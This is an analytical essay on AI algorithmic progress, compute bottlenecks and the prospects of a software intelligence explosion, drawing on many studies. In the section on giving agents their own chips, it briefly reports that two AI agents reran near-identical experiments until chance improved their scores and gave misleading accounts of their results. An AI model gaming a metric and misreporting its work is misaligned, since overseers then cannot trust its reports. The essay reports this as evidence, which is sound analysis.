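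At both 10¹⁶ and 10²² operations, the Transformer's error is about half a unit lower than an LSTM's. But removing another half unit takes more compute when the error is already low. An LSTM would need about 14 times as much compute to match the Transformer at 10¹⁶ operations, and about 1,300 times as much at 10²². This multiple is the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain, and it grows more than ninetyfold between the two scales even though the architecture is the same.

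The Chinchilla rule also became more useful with scale. In 2020, OpenAI advised using most extra compute to add parameters. This was nearly right for models of the size it had tested, but wasted more and more compute as models grew. According to the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, correcting the mistake cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²².

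At that larger scale, the team attributes a factor of 352 to the Transformer, 3.7 to rebalancing model size and data, and 2.6 to everything else, for a total of about 3,360. Measured in doublings, the Transformer and the rebalancing account for 88% of the gain. The team's total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data or many small improvements might explain the difference.

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who expects a large hardware overhang, explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) how Ho and colleagues' method can mislead. If labs had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only built larger ones, the method would have shown algorithms improving the whole time. The apparent rate also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern Transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve at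 all when compared with ordinary Transformers.

### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

The LSTM runs used less than about 10¹⁷ operations, so the result for 2023 extends their line to roughly 100,000 times more compute. Small errors in the slopes therefore change the result a lot. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger, the total gain would be 35,860 instead of 3,360. If it were 25% smaller, the gain would be 485. The first version of the paper reported a gain of 6,930. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is more robust, since it holds across this whole range.

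The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to train large ones, and better training settings could narrow the gap.

Some evidence from larger runs supports them. Their lines imply that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, though other improvements from those three years may have helped. But in Ho and colleagues' statistical model, the Transformer's factor was only about 7, even at 10²⁵ operations. The estimates of 77 and 7 are compatible only if the statistical model attributed much of the Transformer's benefit to something else, such as the passage of time.

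Cunningham and colleagues write that the experiments show "conclusively" that the usual model of software progress is wrong. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew within the range tested, but they can't show how far beyond that range it keeps growing.

### How fast is software improving?

In February 2026, Anson Ho collected the published estimates of software progress in an essay for Epoch AI. Some researchers fitted statistical models. Others picked a score, found the AI models that reached it with the least compute, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The second approach can give absurd results because there are so few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would mean that software improves 244 million-fold a year.

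*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the same approach more carefully. Its weighted average over many score levels was 60-fold a year, but the median was 16-fold and the author's overall guess was 20-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common measure of ability and estimates 6-fold a year, but it has too little data to test whether the gain depends on scale.

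| Basis of the estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical fit to text prediction | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Statistical fit to benchmark scores | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Least compute used to reach each score | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| LSTM and Transformer experiments, extended to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Old and new designs and data, tested at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
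| Ho's own guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because they were calculated in different ways. The two lowest rates come from experiments on initial training, in which models learn to predict text. Ho's guess also covers later training, such as practice at reasoning. Comparisons of benchmark scores reflect some of that later training too, and any benefit from learning from a larger model's output or practising on questions like those in the benchmark. They also reflect the better data that *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* credits with most of the gain.

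Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how the statistical estimates can be biased. Ho and colleagues assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. But some labs are ahead, and they decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the best labs need only modest amounts of data to succeed, small training sets will seem more effective than they are, so the estimates will undervalue data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the best labs also use the most data, the error goes the other way.

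Ho and colleagues' rate of progress could be nine times too high, because they calculate it by dividing by an exponent that describes how much more data helps. That exponent is about 0.04 in their fit but about 0.37 in controlled experiments. With the higher exponent, compute requirements would fall by only about a tenth each year, instead of by almost two thirds. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho calls it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper, but he still thinks software improves several-fold a year because several different approaches support that conclusion.

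Comparing two models trained with the same compute requires little statistical analysis. OpenAI used about as much training compute for gpt-oss-20b in 2025 as it had for GPT-3 in 2020, yet the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. Ho estimates from this an improvement of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, or roughly 30-fold to 3,000-fold over five years. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the newer model uses only 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters for each token, while GPT-3 used all 175 billion, so the same compute can train it on about 49 times as much text.

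Both models used about 3 × 10²³ operations, far more than any of the experiments above, so this is good evidence that software can improve a great deal without more compute. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of better data, and it leaves out the compute used for any larger models that gpt-oss-20b learned from.

GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. Byrnes guesses that this roughly 600-fold saving is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from running the chips more efficiently, and 8 from better data. If he is right, cheaper hardware accounts for 28% of the saving, measured in doublings.

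### Reasoning and the price of a score

Developers publish little about how much compute they use for reasoning training, so nobody has a reliable yearly rate for it. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Arden Berg estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 10 times as much initial training to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, on hard science and mathematics questions. They attributed about half of the benefit to the reasoning training, which helps even when the model answers without thinking at length. The other half requires extra compute every time someone uses the model.

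Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that its index of the best models' abilities rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Larger training runs can't explain all the recent progress, since OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

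*The Price of Progress* (2026), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, provides separate evidence from the price of running models. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, so the result includes the cost of long reasoning. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The programming result comes from so few models that it is also consistent with no improvement.

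The estimate of software's effect uses models that anyone can download and run, because competition leaves sellers of these models little room for profit. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices leaves an improvement of about 3-fold a year. On the science test, software supplied an estimated 70% of the doublings, cheaper hardware 21%, and stronger competition 9%.

These figures describe the cost of running models, which can fall without training becoming more efficient. Byrnes thinks most of the gain comes from small models that learn from ever better large ones. The cost of running the best available model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. On the science test, scores at a constant price improved only about half as fast as scores overall.

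### Dividing the credit

Training compute grows about fivefold a year, or 2.32 doublings. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, it adds another 3.32 doublings, and compute accounts for 41% of the total. Ho's interval for software improvement runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, which puts compute's share between 70% and 29%. Cheaper hardware accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in compute, and cheaper transistors for perhaps a quarter of that. Even if compute's share is 70%, falling transistor prices would explain less than 5% of AI's recent progress.

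Such shares treat compute and software as separate contributions, but the LSTM experiments suggest that they depend on each other. The team estimated that an LSTM would have needed 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations to match what 2023 methods achieved with 1.3 × 10²². This supports McCarthy's view that a good idea can replace an enormous amount of computing. But at only 10¹⁶ operations, about a decade of new methods would have been equivalent to 20 times more compute, less than the 32-fold increase that Moore's law supplies in ten years. Moravec could reply that the new ideas helped so much because compute grew.

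Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which ability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and the quality of the methods. Once methods are ahead of compute, improving them further does nothing until compute catches up. Both gpt-oss-20b and reasoning models improved a great deal without larger initial training runs, which suggests that the limit is less strict in practice.

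Ho and Whitfill both want better experiments. The most useful one would be to train LSTMs and Transformers with far more compute than Gundlach and colleagues had. If the lines keep moving apart at the rate they measured, an LSTM trained with 10²¹ operations should match a Transformer trained with only about 8 × 10¹⁸, a 124-fold gain. If the lines become parallel just beyond the range already tested, the gain will stay near 13-fold. At the B200 rents of late November 2026, the largest LSTM run would cost about $12,000 even at a tenth of the chips' peak speed, plus the cost of finding good settings.

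A result near 124 would support the view that much of the apparently steady progress in software came from using an old idea at a larger scale. A result near 13 would mean that the 22,000-fold estimate is too high, or that much of the gain came from something else, most obviously better data. To test for the effect of data, the experiment should also train each design on both old and new datasets. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* did this with different generations of Transformers, but only up to 10¹⁹ operations.

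## Whether better methods can be found without more compute

Better methods can replace an enormous amount of compute, so a chip shortage would matter less if researchers could find those methods without many chips. Currently, their research uses a great many. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

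Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change will improve a model, so they train models with and without it. Testing on small models takes little compute, but the results can mislead, as they did with OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size. Small tests can also understate improvements that grow with scale, such as the Transformer. To be sure that an idea works, a lab has to test it at close to full size, where one trial can take a large fraction of the compute needed for a final training run.

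AI systems now do some of the work of finding better methods. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation gets 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks independently, for every eight hours of human labour. A lab can start more agents much faster than anyone can build a chip factory. Some forecasters therefore expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster on existing chips. Sceptics reply that the time needed to run experiments would soon limit the agents' progress.

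### How far labour can replace chips

Economists analyze this kind of dispute using the elasticity of substitution. Suppose compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, and a lab adjusts its spending to get the most research for its money. The elasticity is the percentage by which the lab raises its ratio of compute to researchers. If the elasticity is zero, the ratio never changes, as in the factory that needs eight stacks of memory for every chip. Below 1, the two inputs are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits progress. Above 1, they are substitutes, and a lab with plenty of one can manage with little of the other.

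The standard formula is:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here K is compute for experiments, L is research effort by people or machines, and Y is the speed at which methods improve. The weight a, between 0 and 1, determines how much compute matters, and r determines the elasticity, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − r).

If K and L both start at 1, Y is also 1. If K then stays at 1 while L grows without limit, and r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero and Y approaches a^(1/r). With a = 0.5 and r = −0.5, this limit is 0.5^(−2), or 4, so adding researchers could never make progress more than four times as fast. With r = −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32. At r = 0, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a), which has no upper limit as L grows.

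| Research effort, with compute fixed | Speed if r = −0.5 | Speed if r = −0.2 | Speed if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 10.4 | 31.6 |
| 1,000,000 times | 4.0 | 23.6 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 32 | No limit |

The three cases are hard to tell apart at ten times the research effort but differ enormously at a million times. We therefore can't learn much about an explosion from labs whose mix of staff and chips has changed only moderately.

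The caps also depend on a, which at the starting point equals compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that this share is between 59% and 75%. If it is two thirds, the caps fall from 4 to 2.25 and from 32 to 7.6. A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rough check on that guess. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If those two losses would slow a team equally and r is 0, a is 0.59.

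The formula has separate terms for research effort and compute, but the agents that do research also run on chips. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, enough to rent about ten B200s around the clock at late-November rates. The agents probably used fewer chips than that, because list prices include a profit. Still, a lab that adds agents has fewer chips left for experiments unless it buys more chips.

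A cap on the speed of progress doesn't limit how good methods can eventually become. Progress at four times today's speed would be dramatic if it lasted, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so constant research effort tends to bring slower and slower progress. An explosion requires research effort to grow fast enough to offset this slowdown, and research effort can't keep growing that fast for long once it is close to a cap.

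### Two answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI labs. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering wages, staff numbers, compute and the rental price of the chips each lab was probably using.

Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the labs bought far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu used this to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. At that value, when the relative price of compute halves, a lab uses six times as much per employee. The two inputs would then be good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop a lab that had enough AI researchers.

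They then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the lab's largest models, rather than compute as such. Training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Labs nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, so they probably had no good replacement for it. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

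The second estimate has a serious flaw. Few labs reveal how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies nine times training compute. That difference alone would not change the result, because the method depends only on how the ratio of research to training compute varies. But if the ratio is constant, so is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, and the data can't show how labs respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

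The first estimate isn't secure either. When they calculated compute prices differently, the estimated elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes the inputs weak complements. In their model, an elasticity below 1 rules out an explosion unless, implausibly in their view, each discovery makes the next one so much easier that human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves.

### Davidson's replies

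In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who thinks an explosion is possible, answers sceptics who had taken values of r from other industries. A study of American manufacturing, for example, found an elasticity of 0.7, or r of about −0.4, which would cap AI progress at roughly six times its present speed. The estimates of r that Davidson had heard of ranged from −1.2 to −0.15.

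Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. The studies typically observed the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measured the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best researcher. Their median answer was six times as fast. Over longer periods economists also find values of r closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever has become plentiful, which fast-thinking AI systems might do in days.

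His best argument is that better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a lab can run twice as many experiments with such models on the same chips. Software progress would then increase both inputs, so it would be a mistake to hold K constant in the formula.

A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that these must grow as the models do. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI chips. Yet progress in algorithms has not slowed.

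That history is less reassuring than it looks. The number of researchers grew quickly over the same period, which could have hidden the effect of having fewer large experiments. Much of the apparent progress may also have come from using older ideas at a larger scale, which would have required fewer new discoveries than the trend suggests.

In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson accepted another argument for his side, that the ratio of researchers to compute has already changed by several orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. He took this as evidence that r is above −0.2 in the simple formula, but thought it was weaker if progress depends on near-frontier experiments.

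Davidson also thinks a cap below about tenfold is implausible, because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failures early and tune every part of the training process. But the size of the cap is what is in dispute, and he concedes that a sceptic could simply accept a low one. He thinks r most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, so that compute would matter little early in an explosion and a great deal later. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that better software could multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

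Ho and Whitfill get a less favourable answer even with r at 0. They estimate that after 2022 OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighted by their shares of spending, these inputs together grew 3.2-fold, while software efficiency grew about 3-fold, so doubling both inputs slightly less than doubles efficiency. That is a return on research of about 0.96, and an explosion needs more than 1. If compute stays fixed and only labour, a third of the inputs, grows, the return drops to about 0.32. It would still be only 0.67 if software efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho later guessed.

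Their other estimates, which measure research effort by counting published papers, start above 1 but also fall below it after the same correction. Paper counts are a poor measure because ideas move between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a design inspired by work in computer vision.

### What past discoveries cost

Another approach is to add up the compute that researchers used to develop ideas that worked. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) does this for 36 innovations used in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, based on the experiments described in the original papers.

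The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. A B200 at full speed could do them in five hours. A quarter of the innovations used negligible compute, often because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and needed no long training run to prove that they worked. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a way to split training across many chips, took negligible calculation but required chips with a combined speed of 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, equivalent to about 50 H100s.

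Barnett then asked which of the innovations a legal cap on compute would have prevented. About half would still have been possible if the law had limited everyone to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, or to the hardware equivalent of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

However, half the innovations may not account for half the progress. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. The Transformer would have fitted under both caps. The research behind the Chinchilla rule included a training run of nearly 6 × 10²³ operations, hundreds of times GPT-2's. A small lab might have found the rule using much smaller models, but OpenAI had already tried that and got the rule wrong.

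Josephson finds that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The Transformer fits this pattern only partly, because it took little compute to discover but years of larger training runs to show how valuable it was.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, unpublished trials and later tests at larger scale, so they understate how much compute labs used. But they could overstate how much was needed, because researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. Compute per innovation, excluding innovations that needed almost none, grew about 2.5-fold a year. That is faster than chips became cheaper, but half the growth rate of the largest training runs. Successful published experiments have therefore been shrinking relative to the models they help to improve, which supports Davidson's view that researchers can learn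 from small tests. If the trend continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s.

### Chinese laboratories

Chinese labs offer a natural test, because American export controls restrict their access to the best chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, versions of the H100 with slower connections between chips. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about eleven times as many, and that model was no better on most tests.

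DeepSeek's V3 shows that a lab can build a strong model with modest hardware, but not that anyone could have discovered the necessary methods that way. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued in V3, DeepSeek developed five, and he thinks even that share is inflated because companies tend to cite their own work. Some of the other twelve came from labs with far more chips.

Reasoning models raise the same problem. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. But OpenAI had already shown, by releasing o1, that training a model to reason at length works, which spared its followers many failed attempts. OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' output. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but said that the web pages it had collected included answers written by OpenAI's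 models. Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much those answers helped. Copying can't explain everything, because DeepSeek's own engineering also reduced the cost of training.

The chip shortage was also less severe than the export rules suggest. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. At $32,000 each, that would be about 94,000 B200s, though servers and other equipment may account for some of the total.

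### Can AI research speed itself up?

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues worked out the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and chips stayed constant. They measured ability with Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. A tenfold gain in software efficiency adds about 15 points to a model's score. They assumed that 1% more research effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency, because effort and efficiency had both grown about threefold a year.

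With these figures, the threshold is about 15%. If a model one point better makes research 15% more productive, the extra research makes software about 15% more efficient. That improves the model by roughly another point, and the cycle repeats. Below the threshold, each round adds less than the one before, and progress depends on more people or chips.

They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which is about what a 9% gain per point compounds to over 16 points.

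Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. A separate survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Naam calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

The threshold is uncertain too. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, instead of threefold, the calculated threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. If it grows only 2.1-fold, the rate from the LSTM and Transformer experiments, the threshold rises to 23%. Research effort may also be growing faster than the rate used in the model, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The gap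 between 9% and 15% is therefore much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

A shortage of compute can stop an acceleration, though it does not change the condition for one. If AI labour and experiments are complements, each extra point of ability speeds up research less as agents become plentiful while experiments stay scarce. The same happens when AI can improve only some parts of training, or only parts with a fixed ceiling, such as the share of a chip's peak speed that software uses. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts that fade unless AI also learns to improve whatever has become the bottleneck.

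Training compute could be another limit if new methods help only in larger runs. But labs may have found such methods because they kept building larger models and had little reason to look for anything else. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some university labs already do. Companies can also spend the money they earn from better models on more chips, though this loop is slower.

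Economists have not agreed on how to model any of this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), published a month later, considers only whether AI labour can replace human labour and leaves the question of compute limits to future research.

### Giving agents their own chips

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents can make discoveries once they have enough compute. Epoch AI gave 3,000 chip-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a new method for the later stages of training. The goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced the method.

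Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its own method slowed training, and it seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and more compute would have given them more chances to do this. Their reports were also misleading about what they had achieved.

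Two newer models did not match the paper's result, even though they had probably seen the paper during training. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. This is one task with a few models, so it is weak evidence of what the next generation will do.

Agents have fallen short on other open-ended work without running out of resources. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to answer them. The papers' authors rejected both results. The agents had dropped their most ambitious goals within a day and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

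AI agents do better when a single number defines success. Hugging Face gave an agent 11,000 H100-hours to find the best mixture of data for training a small model that handles images and text. The agent raised the model's average score from 58.8% to 62.8%. The human-made mixture it beat had taken more than 200,000 H100-hours of comparisons and experiments, about 18 times as many. The agent started from the findings of that earlier work, so some of those hours also contributed to its success, and the true saving was less than 18-fold.

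Even on measurable tasks, agents can stop finding improvements while they still have money to spend. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, compares how much people and agents improve a program for a given amount of spending. In a test of speeding up a small language model's training, each 1% improvement made by people cost about $2,500. According to Cunningham and colleagues, agents found their first improvements more cheaply but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, including the cost of chips.

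These results suggest that judgment limits today's agents more than compute does. By contrast, Help Net Security reports that human researchers at OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026, as they used more agents and had more compute available. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

Anthropic recently decided to wait at least six weeks before starting to train its next model. In December 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a forecasting model to estimate that the wait would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the wait. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments in the meantime, so the estimate concerns the timing of one large training run and provides little evidence about what would happen if the company had fewer chips.

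### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think that economists have learned most of what they can from existing data. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves its methods. They would also test how often ideas that work in small training runs also work in larger ones. If they usually do, labs can skip most of their large experiments. A third set of experiments would separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms.

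Only a few companies could afford to run such experiments at the scale of the largest models. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers could show which input matters more at present, but not where the cap is, because the differences are too small for any manager to judge. With a = 0.5, doubling research effort speeds up progress by 37% if r is −0.5 and by 41% if r is 0.

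A useful test needs a much larger change in research effort. With a thousand times the effort and the same compute, the speed would rise about fourfold in the first case and 32-fold in the second. No lab can hire a thousand times as many people, but it could run a thousand times as many agents, provided it counts the chips they use as part of the compute. The agents would have to be good enough to do independent research, because a thousand copies of an agent that gives up on its best ideas after a day would not amount to a thousand researchers.
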